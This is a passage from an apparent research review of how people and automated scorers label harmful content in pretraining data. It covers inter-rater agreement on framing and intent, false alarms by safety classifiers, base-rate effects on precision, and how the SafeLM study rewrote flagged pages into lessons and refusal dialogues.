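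*HarmPot* (2024) reports better agreement on a different kind of severity. Three annotators rated about 500 Indian social media posts from 0 to 3 for their potential to lead to physical or sexual violence. Agreement was 0.25 in the first round and 0.53 in the second, after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added new ones and clarified the guidelines. Framing affects the score, because a short text introducing a news link gets a 0, a justification of violence against a community gets a 2 and an explicit call for violence gets a 3. The annotators also recorded why the writer had posted the text, for instance to attack, instigate, praise an act afterwards or calm things down. Those labels are much closer to framing, but the paper reports agreement only for severity.

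Tonneau and colleagues used a far larger sample of 540,000 tweets, each labeled by three annotators. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral. The difference between hateful and offensive depends on whether the tweet attacks a protected group, so this label mostly records the target. Two annotators then judged whether each hateful tweet was violent, which is a matter of severity. Kappa for violence averaged 0.67 across the eight languages, but only 0.49 across samples from four English-speaking countries.

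The two-step procedure is the right one for measuring framing, although none of these labels is a framing label. Annotators answered the second question only for tweets that a majority had called hateful, so hundreds of thousands of easy neutral tweets could not raise the agreement score. In the United States sample, kappa fell from 0.64 for the three-way label to 0.39 for violent versus non-violent hate.

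### Intent

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduced AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 chatbot prompts. Six students read the prompts, described in one sentence what each user wanted, and rated the harm on a four-point scale. More than one student labeled 225 of the prompts. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, the students' agreement (kappa) was 0.55.

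The researchers chose prompts that their filtering models could not classify confidently, so 0.55 measures agreement on hard cases. Most disagreements on the four-point scale were between neighboring levels. But the students were instructed to judge the intent behind any fictional or educational cover story, whereas a framing label would also have to describe the cover story.

Annotators' descriptions of intent did not always match their harm ratings either. One user asked for a comedy sketch that relied on misdirection and only seemed to be about refugees. The annotator neutrally described the user's goal as getting a script for a comedy sketch about refugees, but rated the prompt "Uncertain Harmful".

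In *Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (Subbiah, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), graduate students judged whether each of 90 articles advanced a harmful agenda, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each article had 3.4 raters on average. Cronbach's alpha was 0.78 for the agenda scores and 0.53 for individual features such as propaganda, hate speech and satire.

Cronbach's alpha, unlike Krippendorff's, measures how consistent the raters' combined score is, and it rises as researchers add raters. With 3.4 raters, an alpha of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two raters, and 0.53 to roughly 0.25. Alpha also does not change when one rater is always one point harsher than the others, though that difference would matter to a developer who deletes every document that scores above a threshold.

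The agenda score is closer to framing than a maturity rating is, but it doesn't measure intent alone. The dataset's raters were instructed to assume that an article contained some false claims, and to consider both the scale of its impact and whether it might promote harmful actions or beliefs. A clumsy article written with malice could therefore get the same score as an influential one written carelessly.

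### Promotion and incitement

A few studies define their labels by whether a text promotes something. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) applies its drug label to tweets that encourage, promote or glorify the use of regulated drugs, or mention buying, selling or trying to get them, but not to tweets that merely discuss addiction. The researchers recruited 523 coders, and at least three labeled each of 8,000 tweets. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 across all classes and 0.56 for whether a tweet was sensitive at all.

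The 0.49 also covers profanity, sexual content, attacks on people, self-harm and spam. Only 3.9 percent of the tweets received the drug label, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the coders separated promoting drugs from mentioning them. The coders evidently did not label by topic alone, because "depression" and "triggering" were among the words most typical of the tweets they labeled not sensitive. The definition of self-harm is less useful here because it covers posts that depict self-harm as well as those that promote it.

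Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, criticize taxonomies that mix content, intention and effect, and prefer categories that a viewer can observe. Their category for addictive harms includes both depictions of smoking or drinking and glorification of drugs. Trained students agreed on this category for 87 percent of videos, the highest rate of the six categories, but they did not have to separate showing a drug from praising it.

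The closest evidence on framing comes from *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024). It studied posts that a contractor had collected with keywords related to jihadism and the far right, so the topic was roughly the same throughout. Two trained linguists rated how radical each post was, from neutral content to radical views, propaganda and, at the top, calls for action against others. They also rated how strongly each post called for action. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the real posts and Cohen's kappa for posts written by a language model.

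| | Kappa, radicalization level | Kappa, call for action |
|---|---|---|
| French posts | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| English posts | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Model-written French posts | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Model-written English posts | 0.51 | 0.40 |

These scales mix framing with severity, but to use them a rater must decide whether the writer is reporting a view, holding it or urging others to act on it. Agreement on the real English posts was poor. The linguists were native French speakers, though fluent in English, and they remarked that the English posts were much cruder and more violent in tone. Language ability can't be the whole explanation, because the same two linguists agreed much more on English posts written by a model. Those posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotypical keywords and were apparently easier to rate than posts by real extremists.

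The guidelines also left room for personal judgment, because Riabi and colleagues wanted to study how opinions differ. Their agreement figures are therefore probably lower than those a developer with stricter rules would get. The figures also come from a single pair of raters, so generalizing from them is risky.

### News frames

Communication researchers have studied framing for longer, but they usually use the word to mean the aspect of an issue that a news story emphasizes, such as its cost, legality or fairness. The best-known collection of articles labeled this way is the Media Frames Corpus, which covers immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage and uses 15 frames. According to *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026), undergraduates chose the primary frame for each of its 5,933 immigration articles.

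*Semantic Matching Against a Corpus* (2018) gives two examples of the corpus's "fairness and equality" frame. One complains that immigration rules have changed unfairly, and the other that unauthorized immigration is unfair to people who apply and wait. The two writers would probably vote differently, but raters could agree perfectly on the frame without noticing which side either was on. News frames are therefore more like subtopics than like endorsement or criticism.

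Agreement on news frames is only moderate. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), annotators marked eight time-related frames sentence by sentence and met weekly to calibrate their judgments. Alpha averaged 0.494 for English and 0.588 for German. The study also calculates a separate alpha for whether a sentence has any such frame, while TTP-Eval doesn't make this kind of separation.

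*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a study of news about the war in Ukraine, provides a real parallel to the worked example. Its annotators agreed on 85.7 percent of decisions about nine frames, for a score of 0.71 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half. But in 65.8 percent of decisions, both annotators said the frame was absent. Both saw the frame in 19.9 percent, and just one did in 14.3 percent. So when at least one annotator saw a frame, both did only 58 percent of the time.

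### Why raters disagree

Vague guidelines are the best-supported explanation for disagreement among raters, because researchers have tested their effect in a randomized experiment. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15.

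The third group's result casts doubt on the pretraining rubrics, especially propella-1's short instructions for content safety. If judging framing is like judging hate speech, people using instructions that brief would mostly rely on their own opinions. The improvement in HarmPot fits this explanation, though its annotators had also gained practice by the second round.

Detailed guidelines make raters consistent, but not necessarily right. A rule that every page giving a drug dose is Toxic would produce excellent agreement, but raters would also have to label harm-reduction leaflets Toxic if they give doses. Before trusting a high kappa, a developer should check how raters following the rule label such pages. Röttger and colleagues point out that written rules help here because outsiders can read them and object.

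Expertise is harder to test, because training people for a task largely means teaching them its guidelines. When Jo and colleagues asked whether YouTube videos were harmful, crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.21. Trained communication students agreed on 88 percent of videos, but their kappa was only 0.37. Jo and colleagues attribute the low kappa to imbalance, because 81 percent of the videos were harmful. They also report a coefficient that is less sensitive to imbalance, which was 0.72. But imbalance can't fully explain the low kappa, because two raters who each call 81 percent of videos harmful and agree on 88 percent would have a kappa of about 0.61. The coefficients were probably calculated from a somewhat different set of ratings than the 88 percent figure.

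Further training helped on specific harms. The students at first agreed on only 59 percent of videos for hate and harassment, and on 85 percent after more practice and discussion. But the two linguists who rated extremist posts were also trained, and they agreed with each other less than many less qualified raters did on other tasks.

Knowing the subject may matter more than knowing linguistics. In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), a Portuguese annotator working on Brazilian news had to look up acronyms such as STF, Brazil's supreme court, while a Brazilian colleague often understood why events had happened and what might follow. Extremist writing requires even more background knowledge because it is full of in-group slang and puns. *IYKYK* (2025) adds that experts on terrorism have long disagreed about what counts as extremism, so recruiting experts would not remove every dispute.

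There is little evidence that document length explains the disagreement. The Wattpad excerpts averaged more than 900 words and had some of the lowest agreement, but the web pages in TTP-Eval had some of the highest. The English extremist posts averaged only 38 tokens, and raters still disagreed about them. Length may matter indirectly, if two people skim a long page and notice different parts. Subbiah and colleagues avoided some of this by showing every rater only the first 1,700 characters or so of each article, though this meant raters missed anything that came later.

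Two raters can disagree about framing and both be right, because some documents have more than one framing. In *Framing the News* (2023), two researchers chose the main frame of 50 headlines and reached a reliability of 0.58. When they discussed their disagreements, they found that some headlines had two valid frames. Long articles can certainly have more than one too. For example, a rater who must choose one label for an exposé that reproduces a weapon manual has to decide whether to base it on the reporting or the manual.

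Allowing several labels would help with such pages, but it gives untrained raters more ways to disagree. In the YouTube study, crowdworkers could assign as many categories as they liked. For 39 percent of the videos they judged harmful, no category had the support of two out of three workers.

Some texts are ambiguous. For *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and possible answers, annotators labeled increasingly ambiguous answers over several rounds. Alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28, and the share of answers on which everyone agreed fell from 68 to 46 percent, but this doesn't mean the annotators were getting worse. Ferrao and colleagues also found that their labels were useful despite moderate agreement, since a classifier trained on them did slightly better than one trained on the original labels for the same prompts.

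Values can also divide raters, more on some topics than on others. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) compared Republicans' and Democrats' judgments of which posts were offensive. Agreement between the two groups was 0.34 on general posts, 0.05 on posts about abortion and −0.01 on posts about guns. Raters judging promotion rather than offensiveness could split in much the same way over a post that celebrates owning a rifle. More training will not reveal the true label of such a post. The developer has to choose a rule or keep both answers, as the HarmPot researchers did by deciding to publish each annotator's labels separately.

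Vague guidelines deserve the most weight among these explanations. In the hate speech experiment, better instructions alone raised kappa by more than 0.5 and settled many cases that would otherwise have looked like honest differences of opinion. Detailed rules may be harder to write for framing than for hate speech, though.

### A crossed design

Studies of ordinary web pages can't fully separate topic, framing and operational detail, because the three tend to occur together. Posts that praise homemade guns often explain how to make them, and news reports about them seldom do. A rater could therefore use the presence of instructions to guess the framing, and still agree with everyone else. A better study would vary the three properties independently. For homemade guns, the texts might look like this:

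| Framing | Without operational detail | With operational detail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | News story about a police seizure | The same story with a parts list and assembly steps |
| Condemns | Editorial calling for a ban | The same editorial, reproducing the steps |
| Praises | Post celebrating homemade guns | The same post with the steps attached |

The researchers would prepare similar sets for opioids, massacres and self-harm. Editors would write all six versions from one base page, keeping length and vocabulary as similar as possible. Seventeen base pages for each of the four topics would give 408 documents. The researchers could make up the technical steps, which need only look specific to a rater, to avoid writing a working manual.

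No rater should see two versions of the same page, because comparing them would reveal what the editors changed. Twelve raters who each read 68 documents could cover the whole set twice. They would separately judge what each page discusses, how it treats the subject and whether a reader could follow any instructions in it. The researchers would then calculate alpha for framing within each topic and level of detail. Because every framing is equally common, rare labels would not distort the result.

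The design would also show what kind of errors raters make. If they call the editorial promotional more often once it includes the steps, detail is influencing their judgment of framing. If they judge praise of guns less consistently than praise of opioids, the topic is influencing their judgment of framing. Either result would matter to a developer who wants to store separate scores for framing and detail.

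The same study could test the explanations for disagreement. Half of the raters, chosen at random, would receive a short definition of each framing, and the other half would receive detailed guidelines. Half of each group would be specialists in the subjects. With 12 raters in each of the four combinations, the study would need 48 people. Longer versions of some pages would test the effect of length, and a few pages that deliberately combine two framings would show whether raters notice the mixture or choose only one framing.

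A study of this size would estimate kappa much more precisely than the worked example. With 50 pages, the 95 percent confidence interval around a kappa of 0.39 runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.65, which includes both near-chance and substantial agreement. With 400 pages, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.48. Estimates for a single topic would be less precise, since each topic has only about 100 documents.

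Edited pages are probably easier to judge than real ones. The linguists' kappa for calls to action was 0.40 on model-written English posts and 0.13 on real ones. The researchers should therefore have the same raters judge a sample of real pages on the same topics, and treat agreement on the edited pages as an upper estimate of agreement on a corpus.

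## How often do automated scorers mistake the subject for its treatment?

Automated scorers mistake the subject for its treatment often enough to matter, and they err in both directions. Models have flagged rebuttals of hate speech as hateful, and they have passed bigoted essays that were neatly argued. On ordinary web pages, though, most wrong flags seem to fall on pages with no dangerous subject at all. Clearer instructions can help a scorer that confuses discussing a danger with promoting it, but they will probably do little for one that flags a Christmas worksheet as crime-related.

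Many of the accuracy figures compare one model's output with another's, so an "error" may only mean that a small model's output differed from a larger one's.

### How the SafeLM scorer was made

Maini and colleagues give several accounts of how their data was labeled. In the abstract, they say GPT-4 labeled 10,000 examples. In the main text, they call 10,000 examples "expert-annotated", but also describe using GPT-4o-mini to score the FineWeb-Edu sample. In an appendix, they list a training mixture of 39,000 texts. The more detailed passages suggest that the labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which also labeled the final test.

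The mixture in the appendix adds 9,000 toxic texts to 30,000 random FineWeb pages, because FineWeb alone has too few bad examples. The additions come in equal parts from the message board 4chan, a set of machine-written hateful statements, and online comments already labeled toxic. A scorer can learn from them what abuse looks like, but they probably include few calm manuals or sober histories, so they don't help it much with judging framing.

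The second half of the scorer is the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. The team compared it with four other small models on 128 random FineWeb pages. They could quickly see from this sample whether a model flags harmless pages, but it contained only a handful of seriously unsafe pages, so they could learn little about what a model misses. The Llama models returned badly formatted answers about a quarter of the time. The team fixed this by writing the start of each answer for the model, which left it no room to reason beyond the few words it gave as its reason.

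Two choices make the scoring more likely to flag a page. The higher of the two scorers' marks is used, and when training the larger embedding models, the team weighted errors on pages with any unsafe score 100 times as heavily as errors on safe pages. Both choices favor recall (the share of unsafe pages caught) over precision (the share of flagged pages that are unsafe).

The table gives the main results on held-out pages, with GPT-4o-mini's scores as the standard. Llama Guard is Meta's safety classifier for chatbots, and the two "gte" scorers are embedding models.

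| Scorer | F1 across the six scores | Recall, pages scored 1 or more | Recall, pages scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | n/a | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | n/a | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The combined scorer catches nearly every page that GPT-4o-mini considered even slightly unsafe, which is what Maini and colleagues wanted most. But it gives a score below 3 to a quarter of the pages that deserved at least a 3. If the two scorers made unrelated mistakes, they would both miss only about 15 percent of those pages, so they evidently tend to miss the same ones. The test is also small, since nearly all the figures in the last column are multiples of 1/151, which suggests about 151 such pages and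 a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points.

Llama Guard did poorly partly because its definitions differ from those of the SafeLM scale. The scale marks pages down for mild profanity and unqualified financial advice, which a chatbot safety filter has little reason to flag.

The table reports recall but not precision, and a scorer that gave every page a 5 would get 100 percent in both recall columns. Llama 3.1-8B has the best recall at 3 or more, yet the researchers describe the Llama models as systematically over-scoring. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure" to a cheerful article about a student who had built robotic sunglasses. The article opens with a joke that describes the sun as a massive glowing ball in the sky that sends radiation at people. An even smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for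 "illegal activity".

### The 2026 audit

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on precision in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They ran the gte-large version of the scorer, without Qwen, over part of Dolma 3, a public training corpus. The scorer gave 77.4 percent of documents a 0, 4.7 percent a 3 or more, and 1.0 percent a 5. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

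Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Opus confirmed 2.7 percent as severe and rated 61 percent benign, meaning a 0 or a 1. It lowered 85 percent of the 3s and 98 percent of the 4s. The classifier rarely scored flagged documents too low. Opus raised only 3 of 1,000 documents from a 3 or 4 to a 5.

The typical false alarms were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web domain), piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The rubric accounts for some of these. The SafeLM scale gives a 5 for disclosing personal information without consent, and a WHOIS record may list a registrant's name and address. A safety data sheet explains how a chemical can poison or burn people so that they can avoid it, so flagging one arguably misreads its framing. The false alarms on source code are harder to excuse. The scorer was trained on web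 pages and abusive posts, which may have included too little code to learn from.

The audit covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so it did not measure how many harmful documents scored lower. There could be many, since gte-large missed a third of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or more, as shown in the earlier table.

The other gap is that the reference scores also come from a model, Opus. It may read the scale more leniently than GPT-4o-mini, which would explain many of the small reductions from 3 to 2. A drop from 5 to 0 or 1 is much harder to explain that way, and the list of typical false alarms suggests that Opus was mostly right. People could settle this with little effort by reading a hundred of the documents.

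Minder and colleagues kept the threshold at 3 even though they knew the precision was low. They were adding short written reflections to the flagged documents, so a false alarm only added an unnecessary reflection. Deleting those documents instead would have removed a great deal of harmless text.

### Why rare harms make most flags wrong

When harmful text is rare, even a good scorer can have low precision, because a low false-alarm rate can still produce more wrong flags than right ones. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, describes this as the base-rate problem, long known from intrusion detection in computer security.

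Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = (harmful share × recall) ÷ (harmful share × recall + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 0.1 percent of pages are severe, and a scorer catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million pages, 1,000 are severe and the scorer catches 900. It also flags 49,950 of the other 999,000. Of the 50,850 flagged pages, 900 are severe, a precision of about 1.8 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of severe and harmless pages, the same scorer would have a precision of about 95 percent.

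Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to about 2 percent even if the scorer caught all 1,000 severe pages. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent instead would raise precision to about 47 percent.

The audit fits this pattern. If Opus was right, the classifier wrongly gave a 5 to just under 1 percent of all documents. These false alarms far outnumbered the truly severe documents, which made up only about 4 in 10,000 of the corpus, not counting any severe documents that scored below 3.

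The first scorer flags only 5 percent of pages, so a developer can practically recheck those pages with a much stronger model. In the example, even a second scorer with the same error rates would raise precision from 1.8 percent to about 24 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first scorer's, though they usually won't be entirely unrelated. A second check also can't recover the pages that the first scorer missed.

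### Topical and Toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues built two scorers to apply their Topical and Toxic labels. The first, TTP, is a long prompt for GPT-4 Omni. The second, HarmFormer, is a small model they trained on about 253,000 pages labeled by TTP. It accepts up to 1,024 tokens and labels each page separately for each of the five harms.

The table shows how well each scorer identified Toxic pages. TTP is measured against the two experts' labels in the TTP-Eval benchmark, while HarmFormer is measured against TTP's labels on a separate test set.

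| Harm | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toxic overall | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The overall row doesn't show how much the results varied by subject. Both scorers did well on sexual content, where the subject is usually enough to determine the correct score. They had far more trouble with hate and ideology, where a page that reports a slur or a conspiracy theory can share most of its words with a page that spreads one.

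HarmFormer's high scores for self-inflicted harm are misleading because they measure its agreement with TTP, and TTP was wrong about 41 percent of the pages it flagged for this harm. That percentage is uncertain because TTP-Eval has only 12 Toxic pages in this category. TTP apparently found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 other pages.

For hate and violence, TTP finds 61 percent of the pages that experts label Toxic, and HarmFormer finds 44 percent of the pages that TTP labels Toxic. If these rates held on the same set of pages, HarmFormer would find a little over a quarter of the pages that experts label Toxic, plus any it caught that TTP missed.

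Mendu and colleagues attribute TTP's weak results on hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which relay an incident or a hateful statement without justifying it. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were also reporting pages, and the researchers believe it learned this mistake partly from TTP's labels. This is the clearest case of a pretraining scorer mistaking a subject for its treatment. The mistake can also spread from one scorer to another, since a small model trained on wrong labels has no way to correct them.

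The prompt did not transfer to other models either. With Gemini 2 Flash, precision on Toxic pages fell from 0.87 to 0.76 and recall from 0.79 to 0.55. Recall was 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers expected this because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni, partly on TTP-Eval itself, which may also have inflated the original figures. A developer needs to retest the prompt before using it with a newer model.

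Mendu and colleagues also used TTP to estimate how common harmful pages are, running it on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Each cell gives the percentage of pages labeled Toxic, then the percentage labeled Topical.

| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
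| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Any harm | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

The filtered corpora have two to three times as many Topical pages as Common Crawl. The researchers attribute this to quality filters, which remove shopping pages and leave a larger share of news, health and law pages. A scorer's handling of framing therefore matters more in filtered corpora.

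If the FineWeb figures for hate and violence are right, and a scorer catches 61 percent of the Toxic pages but mislabels 5 percent of the Topical pages as Toxic, about half of its flags would be wrong.

These counts are based on TTP's labels and include its mistakes. The least reliable figure is probably the 1.6 percent of FineWeb labeled Toxic for self-inflicted harm, because TTP had its lowest precision on that harm. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91 percent of the pages labeled Toxic for this harm across the three corpora, and it is not easy to tell a strict diet from a dangerous one.

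### Rebuttals that repeat the claim

Gligorić and colleagues tested this confusion more directly, using replies to hateful statements and to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Experts wrote the replies to hateful statements, while the replies to misinformation included real social media posts. Each reply was paired with the statement it answered, so the two shared a topic and differed only in the writer's stance.

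GPT-4 flagged 8.9 percent of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 11.1 and 22.1 percent, respectively. A widely used toxicity score from Perspective, a moderation service, flagged 20 percent of the replies to hate. One older fake-news classifier flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation, apparently because it was responding almost entirely to the subject.

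The researchers also asked the models directly whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. When GPT-4 answered this question wrong about a reply, it misclassified the reply as harmful 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the first mistake causing the second, but some replies may be hard to read, which could cause both mistakes.

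Certain words made errors more likely. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies that defended Jews but under 1 percent of those that defended migrants. Replies containing "mRNA", "gene" or "vaccine" were more likely to be flagged as misinformation, while those that called a claim "fake" or a "lie" were less likely to be flagged. A scorer with these biases would score an angry denunciation higher than a patient correction, even though the correction may be better training text.

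Quotation marks seemed to make errors more likely, even though they should signal a mention. GPT-4 flagged 29 percent of the replies to hate that contained them, against 7 percent of the others. The 29 percent is apparently only two of seven replies, but the larger set on misinformation shows the same pattern. The researchers suspect that people use quotation marks for the harshest language.

A better prompt defined the distinction between use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4's false alarms fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. The share of truly harmful texts it caught also fell slightly, from 80 to 78 percent for hate and from 92 to 90 percent for misinformation.

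That is a good trade, and a developer could add the same material to a labeling prompt at little cost. None of the three pretraining rubrics explains the distinction this fully. The small scorer that imitates the labels would still have to learn the distinction from examples, and it cannot reason step by step. Current models may need less help than GPT-4 did.

### Bigotry in a reasonable tone

A scorer that relies on surface features is also likely to make the opposite mistake and pass harmful text that sounds respectable. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, tested this with 290 essays written by language models on sensitive questions from an English-language exam, such as one about quotas for women on company boards. The researchers labeled the essays independently and kept only those they all agreed on, leaving 190 harmful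 essays and 100 merely argumentative ones.

GPT-4 Turbo recognized only 46 percent of the harmful essays, though the essays it labeled harmful almost always were. Mistral 7B recognized 34 percent, and Llama 3.1-8B did best with 74 percent. Llama 3.1-8B, which also flagged the robotic sunglasses, labels text harmful readily. That helped here because two-thirds of the essays were harmful, but it is a serious fault on web pages, where very few are.

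The test may exaggerate the problem. Under the basic instruction, models had to choose between "argumentative" and "harmful", but an essay can be both. A model that labels a well-argued sexist essay "argumentative" is not clearly wrong.

Four systems built for grading essays gave harmful essays slightly higher average marks than argumentative ones. Language models gave the harmful essays lower marks, but adding an ordinary grading rubric raised those marks for three of the four models. When Kim and colleagues added a description of discriminatory and hateful content to the instructions, the marks fell again, for example from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 6 for Qwen2-7B. Developers who expect a quality score to also remove harmful text may be mistaken, because polished bigotry may pass a quality filter more easily than a clumsy news report.

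*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models used as moderators, includes a one-sentence example of the same problem. It argues that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, without using a slur or profanity. OLMo-2-7B, which raised few false alarms in general, did not flag it, but two other small models did. Specialized safety classifiers in the benchmark also raised fewer false alarms than general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. Some of those items were outside the harms the classifiers were designed to detect.

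### What is known about propella-1

Less evidence is available on framing for propella-1. Idahl and colleagues compared its labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents. The largest version, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779 for overall agreement, and the smallest scored 0.729.

The overall score of 0.779 is an average over 17 properties, including content safety, text length and business sector. If agreement on safety were 0.3 lower, the overall score would drop by less than 0.02, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model can tell a discussion of a danger from its promotion.

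Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could also hide mistakes that their models share with Gemini, since large commercial models supplied most of the training labels. If those models tend to label sober accounts of a massacre as graphic violence, propella-1 would learn to do the same, and the comparison with Gemini would count those labels as correct. Detecting such errors would require human labels.

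### Framing errors and plain noise

The SafeLM audit gives a rough upper limit on how many wrong flags concern framing. Under the rubric as written, even a brief mention of a crime or weapon earns a 3, so a document that Opus rated 0 or 1 should have no dangerous subject whose treatment the classifier could misjudge. These made up 61 percent of the documents the classifier scored 5. Another 2.7 percent were scored correctly, which leaves at most 36 percent that could be framing errors.

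This estimate assumes that Opus followed the rubric closely. GPT-4o-mini apparently gave many ordinary mentions of crime a 0, and if Opus did the same, some of the 61 percent could be history or news. But Minder and colleagues don't list history or news among the typical false alarms, so plain noise probably accounts for most of the wrong 5s.

HarmFormer's false alarms, by contrast, were mostly framing errors. The difference may come more from the test sets than from the scorers. Mendu and colleagues deliberately left out most Safe pages when they assembled HarmFormer's data, so its test had relatively few spam pages or domain records to misclassify. The audit drew on a raw corpus, where such pages are common, so the same scorer could make mostly framing errors on HarmFormer's test and mostly errors unrelated to framing in the audit.

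*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier for chatbot prompts, attributes some of its false alarms to confusing the mention of a sensitive subject with endorsement of harm. Its examples include questions about family gatherings, which are hardly a sensitive subject, so some of these errors may just be noise. In a notable portion of the other false alarms, the benchmark's label was debatable and the classifier's flag was defensible.

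The prompt can also add noise. When Kim and colleagues told Qwen2-7B to answer as a Black, Indian or White person, its accuracy score on the essays rose by 6 to 7 points, although the essays were unchanged. If an irrelevant phrase can have that large an effect, small differences between scorers are hard to interpret.

A developer can separate the two kinds of error by having a stronger model or a person review a sample of flagged pages. The reviewer checks whether each page touches on a dangerous subject at all and, if it does, how the page treats that subject. Flagged pages that don't touch on a dangerous subject call for a better-trained scorer or a higher threshold. Those that treat one responsibly call for clearer rules on quotation, reporting and criticism, and for training examples that show the same subject treated in different ways.

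## How did safety pretraining use the scores?

The effect of a wrong score depends on what the developer does with the page. Maini and colleagues kept the pages that scored as safe and used language models to write replacements for the rest. They then trained several small models on different mixtures of the resulting data and tested how often each one produced harmful output. The experiment is good evidence that changing the pretraining data can make a small model safer, but it is much weaker evidence that the framing of the data was the reason.

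The study came out as a preprint in April 2025 and later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In both versions, the main result is that the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a model produces the harmful output, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. For the conference, Maini and colleagues added an author, Matt Fredrikson, and described the method as four steps instead of five contributions. They also corrected what looks like a mistake in the abstract. The preprint reports "no performance degradation on standard LLM safety benchmarks", although the method was meant to change the results on those benchmarks. The conference version refers to general tasks instead.

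### What each score led to

The corpus combined FineWeb-Edu with programming, mathematical and synthetic text. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages with high scores for teaching value, so the "raw" data in this experiment had already passed one filter.

| Score | Treatment | Resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The page stays as it is | None |
| 1 to 3 | Llama 3.1-8B rewrites the page as a lesson, podcast, conversation or similar | SafeWeb |
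| 4 or 5 | A model turns the page into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request | RefuseWeb |
| 4 or 5, second step | Llama 3.1-8B turns that dialogue into an article with a moral | Moral Education |

The step from 3 to 4 matters most because a page that scores 3 keeps some of its content, while a page that scores 4 can lose nearly all of it. On a literal reading of the rubric, a short news report of a stabbing scores 3 and becomes a lesson about violence, while a longer report with details of the crime scores 4 and becomes a refusal. The harm-reduction leaflet for people who inject drugs would also become a refusal, perhaps to a user who asks how to inject, which is roughly the opposite of the leaflet's purpose. The scorers were probably more lenient than the rubric's wording, so some of these pages may have scored 0 and stayed in the corpus unchanged.

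False alarms would also have affected the results. The 2026 audit of a related scorer suggested that most pages with a score of 5 were benign. If the scorers made similar mistakes here, many refusal dialogues started from harmless pages, such as chemical safety data sheets. The prompt tells the model to build the user's request from the page's problematic elements, so the model would have to invent some.

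The rewriting prompts describe every subject as sensitive, even when a page scored only 1 for mentioning alcohol. They could therefore turn a cheerful restaurant review into a careful talk about drinking.

### Rewriting for schoolchildren

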